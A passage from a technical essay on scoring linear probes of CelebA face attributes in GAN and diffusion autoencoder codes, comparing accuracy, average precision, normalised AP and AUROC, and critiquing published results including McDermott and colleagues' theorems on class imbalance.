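| Wearing Hat | not male | 2.5% | 97.5% | 97.4% | 45.0% | 18 |
| Earrings | male | 1.3% | 98.7% | 96.3% | 3.0% | 2.2 |
| Narrow Eyes | not male | 11.2% | 88.8% | 93.8% | 29.6% | 2.6 |
| Smiling | not male | 53.8% | 53.8% | 91.5% | 98.0% | 1.8 |
| Arched Eyebrows | not male | 42.2% | 57.8% | 72.3% | 82.6% | 2.0 |

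The four highest accuracies are all within 0.6 points of the accuracy of always predicting "no". For "Smiling", accuracy is about 38 points higher than always predicting the more common label would give. Its AP is only 1.8 times the prevalence, but the highest possible ratio at that prevalence is 1.9.

On faces labelled male, the hyperplane for "Earrings" is less accurate than always answering "no". Out of 10,000 such faces, about 134 would have earrings, so answering "no" every time would make about 134 mistakes. The hyperplane makes 370, and at least 236 of those must be false alarms.

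AP also distinguishes between rare attributes that have nearly the same accuracy. The hyperplane for eyeglasses is slightly less accurate than the one for gray hair, but its AP is almost six times as high. Eyeglasses are about twice as common as gray hair in this group, which explains only part of the difference.

White's results have the same problem with accuracy. He scored each face by comparing its code in another GAN with the difference between the average codes of faces with and without the attribute. His accuracies were 98% for "Bald", 96% for "Gray Hair" and 94% for "Eyeglasses", close to the 97.7%, 95.8% and 93.5% he would have got by always answering "no". His accuracy for "Smiling" was only 68%, but that was 16 points better than always answering "no".

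### How far to trust the estimated prevalences

The prevalences in the table are estimates, because they describe CelebA's photographs and the scored faces were generated. *Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls* (Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues, 2021) found that faces from a Progressive GAN largely reproduced the combinations of age, gender and smiling in its training data. The estimates should therefore be roughly right, but the reported scores show that some are too high.

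Accuracy and AP constrain each other. Suppose a hyperplane's accuracy exceeds that of always answering "no" by an amount Δ. Its correct detections must then outnumber its false alarms by Δ, as a share of all images. AP is lowest if every false alarm outranks every correct detection and the missed positives come last. Even then, with π for prevalence, AP is at least about

0.8 × Δ / π

For "Narrow Eyes" among faces labelled not male, Δ is 5.0 points and π is 11.2%, so AP should be at least 36%, but the reported AP is 29.6%. For "Chubby", AP should be at least 20%, but it is 7.6%. The classifiers must have given these labels to fewer of the generated faces than estimated, at most about 1.0% for "Chubby" and less than 10% for "Narrow Eyes". At that rate, the hyperplane for "Chubby" is at most 0.1 points more accurate than always answering "no".

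The estimate for "Earrings" could be wrong in the other direction. If the classifier gave that label to 3% of the generated male faces, an AP of 3.0% would be no better than chance. Counting the positive labels among the generated faces would settle this.

### Possible reasons for a low AP

This generator always produces the same face from the same code, and the classifier always gives the same face the same label, so the code completely determines the label. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, the mutual information between code and label is as high as it can be, and a low AP means that a linear classifier fitted to 10,000 examples could not use that information well.

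One likely reason is a shortage of positives. By the same estimates, the 10,000 training faces included about 59 labelled gray-haired and not male, 70 or fewer labelled chubby and not male, and 56 labelled male and wearing earrings. Each attribute had a single hyperplane, with 512 weights, for male and non-male faces together, so the fit for gray hair depended mostly on about 360 gray-haired male faces.

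A direction learned from such a sample can partly track gender, which doesn't help to rank faces of the same gender. Doubinsky and colleagues measured this by moving codes along a direction for glasses and scoring the resulting faces with a classifier. With a direction learned from an ordinary sample, the score for glasses rose by 0.39 and the score for "male" by 0.34. With one learned from 1,000 codes balanced across glasses, gender, smiling and age, the increases were 0.32 and 0.07. But they also replaced the SVM with a line between the two classes' average codes, so balancing may not explain the whole difference.

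Scarcity can't be the whole explanation. Among the training faces labelled not male, about 130 were positive for "Eyeglasses" and probably several hundred for "Narrow Eyes", but the AP for "Narrow Eyes" was half as high. A learning curve would show how much scarcity matters, and it would be easy to produce because a generator can make as many faces as needed.

Errors in the labels are another possible cause. On real photographs, the classifiers that supplied the labels had a mean AP of 83.9% for the attributes that Ramaswamy and colleagues considered consistently labelled and independent of gender, but 66.3% for the six they considered inconsistently labelled. The classifiers probably made more mistakes on rare combinations, such as men with earrings, and those mistakes would lower the AP of even a hyperplane that matched the visible attribute perfectly.

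In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) reduced this problem by training on clear cases. They generated 500,000 faces and, for each attribute, kept the 10,000 with the highest classifier scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. On held-out faces from this selection, their Progressive GAN hyperplanes were all more than 95% accurate. On the other 480,000 faces, they report only "over 75%" accuracy. They suggest that a similar drop with StyleGAN, a later generator, occurred because the classifier mislabelled ambiguous faces. That is plausible, but the selected faces would be easier to separate even with correct labels, because they are the extreme cases.

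Third, some attributes may not be linear in the code. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) explains how this could happen. Suppose the training photographs include no men with long hair. The generator should then never produce one, but the random codes still fill the whole space, and each has to become some face. The generator has to bend the mapping from codes to faces to close the gap, so a flat boundary no longer fits. This would affect rare combinations most, including men with earrings.

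StyleGAN, which Karras and colleagues introduced in that paper, converts the random code z into a second code, w, which can have any distribution. To compare the two, they fitted a linear SVM for each of CelebA's forty attributes and measured how uncertain the label remained once they knew which side of the hyperplane a code was on. They added up these conditional entropies and took the exponential, so a perfect score is 1. The codes of a traditional generator scored 10.78 and StyleGAN's w scored 3.79, which is good evidence that w is more linear overall.

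However, this score has a weakness similar to accuracy's. Rare attributes have little entropy to begin with, so even a useless hyperplane for one of them adds very little to the sum. A good total is therefore weak evidence that the hyperplanes for rare attributes work.

Comparisons with nonlinear classifiers suggest that nonlinearity is part of the explanation. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, which used codes from StyleGAN3, reports about 3% higher test accuracy for neural networks than for linear classifiers on some facial features. *TunaGAN* (2019) also reports better separation with a small neural network than with a linear SVM, but the network had 20,000 training examples and the SVM only 3,000.

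Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried fitting a separate hyperplane for each gender. For attributes whose labels seemed to depend on gender, such as "Young", this reduced the average gender gap in the final classifiers' false negative rates from 21.4 to 17.2 points, so a single hyperplane was probably a poor fit for them. For the group that includes "Chubby", "Gray Hair" and "Earrings", the gap fell only from 13.9 to 13.1 points. This is weak evidence against these attributes having a different direction for each gender, because the separate fits would have had even fewer positives to learn from.

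### The conclusion about separability

Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that most attributes are "well separated with the estimated hyperplanes", except highly skewed ones, which have too few examples from one gender.

The table supports this for "Smiling", "Mouth Slightly Open" and "High Cheekbones", whose APs are above 80% in both groups. The skewed attributes include the worst results, but "Narrow Eyes" has APs of only 29.6% and 26.4% even though it is almost evenly divided between the genders, with 56% of its positives labelled not male. Across all 26 attributes, mean AP is 62.9% for faces labelled not male and 55.7% for those labelled male. The average accuracies, 87.4% and 86.9%, make the separation look better than it is. A safer conclusion would be that most attributes are linearly recoverable, some of them very well.

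The hyperplanes may still have been good enough for their purpose, since Ramaswamy and colleagues found no obvious relationship between a hyperplane's quality and how much the added faces helped the final classifier. The gender gap in false negative rates shrank by 7.0 points for "Gray Hair", with APs of 10.4% and 32.9%, but grew by 1.1 points for "High Cheekbones", with APs of 95.2% and 83.5%. These differences are uncertain for any single attribute, and an attribute that starts with a small gap has less room to improve.

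## Average precision over forty face attributes in diffusion autoencoders

The GAN in that study had no encoder, so Ramaswamy and colleagues could score its hyperplanes only on generated faces with machine-made labels. A diffusion autoencoder has an encoder as well as an image generator, so researchers can probe its codes for real photographs using CelebA's own labels. Several teams have reported the mean AP of linear probes over all forty attributes for such models, and their results form a small benchmark.

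### How a diffusion autoencoder makes its code

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. In training, each image x₀ is mixed with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

The step t usually runs up to 1,000. As t grows, ᾱ_t falls from 1 to almost 0, so x_t contains more noise. The network learns to estimate the original image, or equivalently the noise, from x_t. To generate a new image, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time.

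A diffusion autoencoder adds an encoder, which turns the clean image into a code z, typically of 512 numbers. The denoising network acts as a decoder and receives both z and the noisy image. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the decoder's error, so the encoder learns to supply information missing from the noisy image. This training needs no attribute labels. Preechakul and colleagues proposed this design, Diff-AE, in 2022, and scored linear probes on its codes by AUROC.

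Three later models changed how the code is trained. PDAE starts from a finished diffusion model, freezes it, and trains an encoder and a second decoder to correct its errors. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Diffusion Time-steps for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, kept PDAE's architecture but divided the code into 64 parts, each tied to a range of noise levels. Their model, DiTi, estimates the image as

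x̂₀ = u(x_t, t) + w_t g(z̄_t, t)

where u is the frozen diffusion model, g is the new decoder and w_t is a fixed weight. PDAE gives g the whole code at every step. DiTi gives it z̄_t, in which the parts assigned to later steps are set to zero.

The reason for this design is that noise hides small differences between images before large ones. For two images a distance d apart, Yue and colleagues show that even an ideal denoiser would take one for the other with probability

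½ [1 − erf(√ᾱ_t d / (2√(2(1 − ᾱ_t))))]

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. When ᾱ_t is 0.04, this probability is 42% for images 2 units apart but only 15% for images 10 units apart. A slight change of expression should therefore disappear at an earlier step than a change of hairstyle. If each part of the code has to replace what has just disappeared, different parts should learn different attributes.

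Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Bridge Autoencoders for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, addressed another problem with Diff-AE, which needs both the code z and the particular noise image that leads back to a photograph to reconstruct it accurately. Some of the information about the photograph is therefore in the noise image, where a probe on z can't reach it. Their model, DBAE, computes the noise image from z, so everything the decoder receives about the photograph passes through z. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, reconstructions from the 512-number code alone scored 0.677 for Diff-AE and 0.920 for DBAE.

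### The protocol and the scores

Yue and colleagues trained each encoder without labels, either on CelebA's training images or on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 faces from Flickr. They then tested linear probes for CelebA's forty attributes on its official test split and averaged the AP across attributes. Kim and colleagues adopted this protocol, training the probes on the labels of CelebA's training split, and copied the older models' scores from the DiTi paper.

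| Model | Mean AP, encoder trained on CelebA | Mean AP, encoder trained on FFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR without augmentations | 34.7% | not reported |
| DiffuseVAE | 39.5% | not reported |
| IB-GAN | 44.2% | 42.8% |
| β-TCVAE | 45.0% | 43.2% |
| SimSiam | 51.7% | not reported |
| SimCLR | 59.7% | 60.8% |
| PDAE | 60.2% | 59.7% |
| Diff-AE | 60.3% | 60.5% |
| DiTi | 62.3% | 61.4% |
| DBAE, fixed code for each image | 65.0% | 65.6% |
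| DBAE, random variation in the code | 65.5% | 66.4% |

β-TCVAE and IB-GAN are earlier models designed to store different attributes in different numbers of the code. SimCLR and SimSiam don't generate images. They learn to give similar codes to altered copies of the same picture. DiffuseVAE combines a diffusion model with an older kind of autoencoder, and its images were cropped slightly differently from the rest.

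Both papers describe these scores as "accuracy", which could mislead a reader. Always giving the more common answer would be right about 80% of the time on average across CelebA's attributes, so an accuracy of 62.3% would be worse than that. The chance level for mean AP is only about 23%, the average of the forty prevalences. Neither the DiTi paper nor the supplement to *Exploring Diffusion Time-steps for Unsupervised Representation Learning* gives a reason for choosing AP.

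The supplement reports standard deviations over five random seeds of 0.083 points for DiTi and 0.013 for PDAE, which are small compared with the 2.1-point gap between the two methods. Such a small spread suggests that only the probes were retrained each time. Retraining the encoders would probably produce more variation, and a claim that one training method beats another has to account for that variation. DBAE's 3.2-point lead over DiTi has the further weakness of comparing results from two teams.

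### Why Diff-AE scores 60% on one measure and 0.93 on another

Khungurn, Seripanitkarn and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Diffusion Autoencoder Training for Image Reconstruction Quality*, trained a new Diff-AE on CelebA using the original method and fitted one linear probe per attribute. The mean AUROC was 0.926. A mean AP of 60.3% looks like the result of a much worse model when compared with that AUROC.

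Most of the contrast comes from how the two measures treat rare attributes. Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with equal variance for positives and negatives, and its AUROC is 0.926. The AP would be about 0.93 at a prevalence of 50%, 0.80 at 20%, and 0.39 at 2%. More than a third of CelebA's attributes have a prevalence below 10%, so they pull the mean AP down even when the probes rank most pairs of faces correctly.

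This may not explain the whole gap, because applying the same assumption to the AUROC that Khungurn and colleagues report for each attribute gives a mean AP of close to 80%. The benchmark figure may be lower because real scores include more negatives near the top of the ranking than normal distributions predict, which would hurt AP far more than AUROC. Wrong labels alone could cause this, since a bald man whom CelebA labels "not bald" counts as a false alarm. The probes or codes behind the 60.3% may also have been worse, since the two teams produced them separately. Calculating both measures from a single set of probe scores would settle the question.

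Differences in data make other published AUROCs even harder to compare. Preechakul and colleagues used CelebA-HQ, a selection of 30,000 sharper images. Proszewska, Malkin and Siddharth (2025), in *On Designing Diffusion Autoencoders for Efficient Generation and Representation Learning*, split CelebA at random into training, validation and test sets (8:1:1). Unlike the official split, a random split puts photographs of the same celebrity in both the training and test sets. They chose AUROC because of "class imbalance", which leads other researchers to prefer AP.

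The AUROC results also show that a code can hold more information without making attributes easier to predict with a linear probe. Khungurn and colleagues developed a training method with a first phase in which the decoder receives only pure noise alongside the code, so it has to rely entirely on the code. On CelebA, this raised the similarity of reconstructions from 0.819 to 0.870 but lowered the mean AUROC from 0.926 to 0.920. Similarly, the DBAE version with a fixed code for each image reconstructed faces better than the version with random variation, but had a slightly lower mean AP. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, total information and linearly usable information moved in opposite directions, although the changes in the probe scores were small.

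### Colour in SimCLR and brown hair in DiTi

Yue and colleagues also use scores on single attributes to explain why one code is better than another. They argue that SimCLR does poorly because its training discards colour. SimCLR learns to treat altered copies of a picture as the same, and some of those copies have changed colours, so the encoder has little reason to record the colour of hair or skin. As evidence, Yue and colleagues point to DiTi's large advantage over SimCLR on "Pale Skin".

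The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. One check in the supplement removed all of SimCLR's alterations, and the mean AP fell to 34.7%. This shows that SimCLR needs some alterations, but it doesn't isolate the effect of colour. That would require a version trained with every alteration except the colour changes. If this version improved on hair and skin colour but not on "Smiling", the explanation would be much stronger.

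A loss of colour can't easily explain SimCLR's overall rank either, because that rank depends on the training images. SimCLR ranks below PDAE and Diff-AE when the encoders are trained on CelebA, but above both, and only 0.6 points below DiTi, when they are trained on FFHQ. Its rank also depends on the task. When Yue and colleagues fitted linear predictions of continuous attribute ratings for another set of faces, the correlation with the true ratings was 0.474 for SimCLR and 0.596 for PDAE, even though their mean APs on CelebA differ by only half a point.

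DiTi beat PDAE on all forty attributes, with the largest gain on "Brown Hair". Yue and colleagues note that brown hair is correlated with being female. They suggest that PDAE's code, which mixes everything together, may rely on such correlations instead of recording the attribute itself. If so, PDAE's probe should do particularly badly when gender doesn't help identify brown hair. Scoring the probes separately on faces labelled male and not male, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did for their hyperplanes, would test this.

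A simpler explanation is that hair is among the features that diffusion autoencoders record least reliably. When Khungurn and colleagues changed the training method in a way unrelated to separating attributes, the AUROC for "Brown Hair" fell from 0.857 to 0.822, the largest drop of any attribute. The next largest drops were for straight and wavy hair. Kim and colleagues also found that DBAE's gains over PDAE were large for shadows and hair, which they explain by the details that PDAE leaves in the noise image. Hair attributes therefore responded strongly to three different changes in training, so it is risky to treat a gain on one of them as evidence for any particular theory.

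### Does a high AP show disentanglement?

A code is disentangled if it stores attributes separately, so that someone can change one without affecting the others. Yue and colleagues present DiTi's higher AP as evidence that its code is disentangled. They reason that a probe on a disentangled code can give large weights to the few numbers that matter and ignore the rest, which should make its predictions more reliable.

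The converse doesn't follow, because a linear probe reads the whole code and can undo any linear mixing. Let M be an invertible matrix, and replace every code z with z′ = Mz. If w was the probe's weight vector for the old code, the weight vector

w′ = (Mᵀ)⁻¹ w

gives w′·z′ = w·z. Every image keeps exactly the same score, so the ranking and the AP don't change at all. If M is a rotation, w′ is also the same length as w, so a standard penalty on large weights makes no difference.

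For example, suppose one code stores the strength of a smile, s, and the visibility of glasses, g, as separate numbers, while another stores s + g and s − g. A probe for smiling can add the second code's two numbers and halve the result, so it works as well as a probe on the first. But changing just one number in the second code can't edit the smile alone, because it also changes the glasses.

The benchmark gives little support for treating AP as a measure of disentanglement. β-TCVAE and IB-GAN were designed to disentangle attributes but are near the bottom of the table. Yue and colleagues attribute this to weaker models, which is reasonable, but it means that a model's power can matter more to AP than its disentanglement. They also tried a version of DiTi in which each example trained only the part of the code assigned to the current step. They report that this improved disentanglement,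 but mean AP barely changed, at 62.4% compared with 62.3% for the standard version. Dividing the code into 16, 32 or 128 parts instead of 64 also made little difference, with APs between 61.9% and 62.1%.

Kim and colleagues measured disentanglement separately, using codes of 32 numbers. They used each number by itself to predict each attribute, and counted an attribute as captured if the best number had an AUROC of at least 0.75. They then added up the gaps in AUROC between the best and second-best numbers for the captured attributes. They left out attributes closely tied to others.

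| Model | Disentanglement score | Attributes captured |
|---|---|---|
| Diff-AE | 0.155 ± 0.010 | 2.0 |
| DBAE | 0.124 ± 0.078 | 2.2 |
| DBAE with a penalty on dependence between numbers | 0.362 ± 0.036 | 3.8 |

Plain DBAE was no better than Diff-AE on this measure, although its longer code had a mean AP 5.2 points higher. The score improved only with an explicit penalty, and even then single numbers captured fewer than four attributes on average. The measure gives little credit to a code that keeps an attribute in its own small group of numbers, which is what DiTi aims for.

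Yue and colleagues have better evidence than AP for their claim. DiTi's probes had more weights close to zero and more large weights than PDAE's, and rotating the code would destroy that pattern. The sizes of weights are still an imperfect guide, because multiplying one number in the code by ten divides its weight by ten. Yue and colleagues also edited faces by changing only some parts of the code. Parts tied to little noise mainly changed expressions, those in the middle changed facial proportions and glasses, and those tied to heavy noise changed hairstyle and pose. These examples suggest that different parts of the code control different features, at least in separating fine features from coarse ones.

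The average precision scores don't show, however, that each attribute is encoded in its own part of the code. According to the supplement, the training objective doesn't guarantee this. A disentangled code would minimise the objective, but so could other codes, because a part meant for one attribute may also retain some information about another. Fitting probes to each of the 64 parts separately would be a more direct test. If the code is disentangled, probes on a few parts should predict "Eyeglasses" well, and probes on the others should do little better than chance, except where those parts encode correlated attributes.

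### What an average over forty attributes hides

Mean AP gives each attribute equal weight, but the attributes have very different chance levels. A random ranking has an AP of about 83% for "No Beard" and about 2% for "Bald", so a probe can add at most 17 points for the first and 98 for the second. Most of the room for improvement is in the rare attributes, but their APs are uncertain because they have few positives, and some of their labels are especially poor.

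The same difference in mean AP can come from different patterns across attributes. The 2.1 points between DiTi and PDAE total 84 points over forty attributes. That could be a gain of about 2 points on each attribute, or about 8 points on ten of them and nothing on the rest. The attribute-by-attribute results of Yue and colleagues rule out the second pattern.

Comparing attributes with one another is even harder. Khungurn and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.988 for Diff-AE's "Bald" probe and 0.981 for its "Smiling" probe. If the scores are normally distributed, these correspond to APs of about 0.82 and 0.98. Anyone who compared the APs would conclude that the code represents smiles much better than baldness, even though the baldness probe separates its two classes slightly better.

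### Normalised AP

One remedy is to calculate precision as if every attribute were equally common. Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, introduced a normalised AP of this kind for systems that find objects in photographs, where some classes of object also appear much more often than others. For a probe, it is enough to replace the real prevalence π with a fixed reference value π₀ in the formula for precision:

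normalised precision = π₀R / (π₀R + (1 − π₀)F)

The recall R and the false positive rate F still come from the full test set. Averaging the normalised precision over the positives gives the normalised AP. With a reference value of 15%, the example above would give about 0.95 for "Bald" and 0.92 for "Smiling", which ranks the two attributes in the same order as their AUROCs.

In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used normalised AP to compare CelebA attributes. They trained whole ResNet-50 networks, not linear probes, on a subset of 30,000 images.

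| Attribute | Approximate prevalence in CelebA | Normalised AP |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 6.5% | 0.998 |
| Male | 42% | 0.994 |
| Blond Hair | 15% | 0.96 |
| Wavy Hair | 32% | 0.80 |

The rarest of these attributes has the highest score, and wavy hair has the lowest although it is twice as common as blond hair. Normalisation removes the direct effect of prevalence, so the low score for wavy hair must have another cause. Serianni and colleagues suggest inconsistent labels. Normalisation can't correct these or make up for a shortage of positive examples in training.

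The choice of reference value can affect which of two probes scores higher. A low value gives more weight to the very top of the ranking, while a high value penalises false alarms less. Researchers therefore need to state the value they used when they report normalised AP. Normalised AP also does not measure how many false alarms a user would face in the original collection, so it is best reported alongside ordinary AP.

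### Balanced samples

Another remedy is to test every probe on equal numbers of positives and negatives. Badrinath, Bhalla and colleagues (2024) did this in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, which compares five image generators trained on CelebA, including a GAN, a diffusion model and a normalizing flow (a model that turns codes into images by a series of reversible steps). They tested each probe on 100 images with the attribute and 100 without it, and reported accuracy, so a probe that always gives the same answer scores 50% for every attribute.

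Badrinath and colleagues also balanced the training sets, which left rare attributes with far fewer examples. For each attribute, they counted the images with and without it among the first 9,000, then used 80% of the smaller count from each class. At CelebA's usual prevalences, the probe for "Smiling" would get about 6,900 training images and the probe for "Bald" only about 330. The flow's codes have 12,288 numbers, so the probe for "Bald" would have about 37 times as many weights as examples. They limited the weights with a penalty, but a low score for a rare attribute could still reflect a lack of examples more than a fault in the code.

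Small test sets also make the results imprecise. With 200 images, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 80% is about 5.5 points either way. Badrinath and colleagues tracked the flow's probes during training and found that accuracy on most attributes levelled off by the sixth of 26 passes through the data. They take this as a sign that the structure of the code forms early. They may be right, but a test this small could easily miss a later improvement of two or three points.

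Giving the negatives less weight, so that the two classes count equally, produces a balanced score without discarding images. For AP, this is the same as normalising with a reference value of 50%, so the ordinary AP is still needed beside it. CelebA's test split has about 420 bald faces and 19,500 others, and keeping all the negatives makes the estimate of the false positive rate much more precise.

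## The dispute over average precision and AUROC

Normalised AP and balanced samples both remove prevalence from a probe's score. Whether prevalence belongs in the score is part of a long-running dispute over AP and AUROC. Critics of AUROC say it hides poor performance on rare attributes, while critics of AP say it mixes the quality of a ranking with the rarity of the attribute. Neither side defends accuracy. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), who argue for AUROC in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, also reject accuracy for rare positives.

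### The case for average precision

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated two classifiers that have the same AUROC but make different mistakes. The first has good early retrieval, meaning that nearly all the highest scores belong to positives. Its positives' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, while most of its negatives score close to 0. The second has poor early retrieval because its negatives' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so many of them rank near the top with the positives, most of which score close to 1. The AP figures below follow from these score distributions.

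| Simulated classifier | AUROC | AP, 1 negative per positive | AP, 10 negatives per positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good early retrieval | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Poor early retrieval | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

The classifier with poor early retrieval finds half the positives at a false positive rate of 16%. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, that means 500 correct detections and about 160 false alarms. With 10,000 negatives, it means about 1,600 false alarms, but the point on the ROC curve is the same. Saito and Rehmsmeier worry that people who look only at the ROC curve will miss this increase in false alarms.

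They found a similar conflict among real programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, short molecules that regulate other genes. One test set had 111 true genes among 13,555 candidates, a prevalence of 0.8%.

| Program | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| RNAmicro | 0.886 | 0.054 |
| MiRFinder | 0.772 | 0.106 |
| ProMiR | 0.711 | 0.035 |
| miPred | 0.707 | 0.024 |
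| RNAfold | 0.706 | 0.015 |

RNAmicro has the highest AUROC, but MiRFinder has twice its precision-recall area. Their order by area is uncertain because the confidence intervals that Boyd and colleagues recommend overlap, running from about 0.06 to 0.18 for MiRFinder and from 0.02 to 0.12 for RNAmicro. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe every program except MiRFinder as close to random, which seems too harsh on RNAmicro, since its area is more than six times the chance level. RNAmicro ranks true genes much better than chance would, but they are so rare that most of its top candidates are still false.

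*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to scores for medical image analysis by a consortium of 73 researchers, gives a simulated example in which AUROC is 0.95 and AP is 0.32. An AUROC of 0.95 means that, on average, 5% of the negatives rank above a positive. If a screening programme tested 100 ill people and 9,900 healthy ones, an average of about 495 healthy people would rank above each ill person. A hospital that looked only at the AUROC might not expect so many unnecessary biopsies.

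The guide's advice is more balanced than this example suggests. It recommends AUROC for comparisons across data sets, because AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence. It recommends AP when the rare class matters most and the test set has the same prevalence as the real population. For researchers who can't decide, it recommends reporting both.

### Theorem 1: the same errors with different weights

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, set out to refute the general claim that AP is the better score whenever positives are rare. Their first theorem writes the two scores in nearly the same form. Let F(t) be the false positive rate at threshold t, q(t) the share of all examples that score above t, and π the prevalence. E₊ stands for the average over thresholds placed at the scores of the positives. Then

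AUROC = 1 − E₊[F(t)]

AP = 1 − (1 − π) E₊[F(t) / q(t)]

The first formula restates the earlier count of pairs, because F(t) at a positive's score is the share of negatives that outrank that positive.

The second formula comes from Bayes' rule. AP is the average precision at the positives, and precision is one minus the chance that a flagged example is negative. By Bayes' rule,

P(negative | flagged) = P(flagged | negative) × P(negative) / P(flagged) = F(t)(1 − π) / q(t)

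The precision at threshold t is one minus the share of flagged images that are negatives, and averaging it over the positives gives AP. AUROC and AP both add up false positive rates, but AP divides each one by the share of images flagged at that threshold, so a false positive lowers AP more when the probe has flagged few images.

Two rankings of 4 bald faces among 100 images make the difference concrete. Ranking A is the earlier example, with the bald faces at places 1, 3, 8 and 20. Ranking B has them at places 6, 7, 9 and 10. The numbers of negatives above the four bald faces are 0, 1, 5 and 16 in A, and 5, 5, 6 and 6 in B. Both add up to 22, so both rankings have an AUROC of 0.943. For AP, each count is divided by the number of images flagged at that point, including the bald face itself:

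A: AP = 1 − (0/1 + 1/3 + 5/8 + 16/20) / 4 = 0.560

B: AP = 1 − (5/6 + 5/7 + 6/9 + 6/10) / 4 = 0.296

Which ranking is better depends on how it will be used. A has two bald faces in its top 3 images, and B has none. But B has all four in its top 10, while A has three, and someone who needs every bald face would have to look through 20 images in A. AP is much higher for A, although B would serve that person better.

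McDermott and colleagues conclude that the main difference between the scores is "not class imbalance at all" but how they weight different parts of the ranking. This is only partly right, because the weights become more unequal as the attribute gets rarer. The next table shows the same comparison with the negatives reweighted or copied, as in the earlier example.

| Negatives per bald face | AUROC of both | AP of A | AP of B |
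|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.899 |
| 24 | 0.943 | 0.560 | 0.296 |
| 240 | 0.943 | 0.312 | 0.042 |

In the balanced version, the choice between AP and AUROC hardly matters for these rankings. With 240 negatives per bald face, however, A's AP is more than seven times B's. Choosing the wrong score therefore matters more when the attribute is rare, but rarity doesn't determine which score is right.

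### Theorem 2: correcting one mistake

The second theorem is about the smallest possible improvement to a ranking, which is to correct one mistake by swapping a negative with the positive directly below it. It states that every such correction raises AUROC by the same amount, and that a correction nearer the top raises AP by more.

The statement about AUROC is always true because each swap corrects exactly one pair. The statement about AP is also true in ranking A, where AP rises by 0.083, 0.013 and 0.003 for the second, third and fourth bald faces.

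In ranking B it fails. Only two of the bald faces have a negative directly above them. Moving the first from 6th to 5th raises AP by 0.008, but moving the third from 9th to 8th raises it by 0.010. In general, moving the k-th of P positives from place r + 1 to place r raises AP by

k / (P × r × (r + 1))

The proof omits the factor k. It assumes that a swap removes one false alarm while the number of flagged images stays fixed, but the swap also reduces the number flagged at the positive's score by one. The theorem still holds whenever precision stays level or falls from one mistake to the next, as it usually does in a good ranking. It can fail when positives cluster below a group of high-scoring negatives. The broader point still holds that AP gives the most weight to the top of the ranking.

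McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUROC when nobody knows how people will use a model, since there is then no reason to value one correction above another. They also recommend it when missed positives are very harmful, because the important mistakes are then low in the ranking. They recommend AP when false alarms are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing a few molecules for costly laboratory tests.

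Supporters of AP can reply that AUROC's equal weights are a choice too. CelebA's test set has about 19,500 faces that are not bald. Moving a bald face up past 1,000 of them raises AUROC by the same amount whether it moves from place 1,001 to the top or from place 10,001 to 9,001. Few people searching a collection would notice the second change. Equal weights are most defensible when the question is about the code as a whole rather than a particular search.

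The choice between AP and AUROC doesn't matter for the best possible probe, even if that probe makes errors. Such a probe ranks examples by their likelihood ratio, which compares how common a code is among positives and among negatives. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other ranking has higher recall at any false positive rate, so no other ROC curve is above this one at any point. By a result of Davis and Goadrich, the same is true of its precision-recall curve, so this ranking has both the highest AUROC and the highest AP. A linear probe usually can't reproduce this ranking exactly, so the choice of score determines which of its errors count most.

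### Theorem 3: groups with different prevalence

The third theorem concerns fairness. Suppose the examples belong to two groups, the attribute is much rarer in one of them, and the model is perfectly calibrated for that group, so that 30% of its members with a score of 0.3, for example, are positive. As the attribute's prevalence in that group approaches zero, the chance that the most valuable correction for AP involves only members of the other group approaches one.

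The proof uses the fact that, in a calibrated group with prevalence π, the share of members who score above t is at most π/t. When π is tiny, almost nobody in the group gets a high score, so the mistakes at the top of the ranking all involve the other group. Theorem 2 implies that correcting those mistakes raises AP the most.

The limit is too extreme to show that AP is worse than AUROC in this respect. If the test set has a fixed size, the low-prevalence group eventually has no positives, and its members all score below the other group's positives. Every remaining mistake, including one chosen at random, then lies within the high-prevalence group. Useful evidence has to come from groups where the attribute is rare but still present.

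McDermott and colleagues simulated two such groups, with prevalences of 5% and 1% and an AUROC of about 0.85 in each. In one experiment, they corrected one mistake at each of 50 steps. They chose a mistake at random to represent optimising AUROC, and the highest-ranked mistake to represent optimising AP. The high-prevalence group gained much more under the AP rule. This partly follows from the design, because they based the AP rule on Theorem 2 instead of calculating which correction raises AP most.

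The other experiment is more convincing. At each of 25 steps, the simulation generated a few random reshuffles, in which no example moved more than three places, and kept the one with the best AUROC or the best AP. Choosing by AUROC improved both groups. Choosing by AP improved the high-prevalence group but lowered the AUROC of the low-prevalence group. But each group had only 100 members, so the low-prevalence group had one positive and the high-prevalence group had five. Repeating the simulation on 20 random datasets helps, but larger groups would give a better estimate of the effect's size.

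They then tested the idea on four real datasets, dividing each by sex and by race.

| Dataset and outcome | Groups | Higher prevalence | Lower prevalence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income above $50,000 | sex | 30.1% | 10.7% | 2.81 |
| Adult | race | 24.6% | 12.2% | 2.02 |
| MIMIC: death in intensive care | race | 13.9% | 9.3% | 1.49 |
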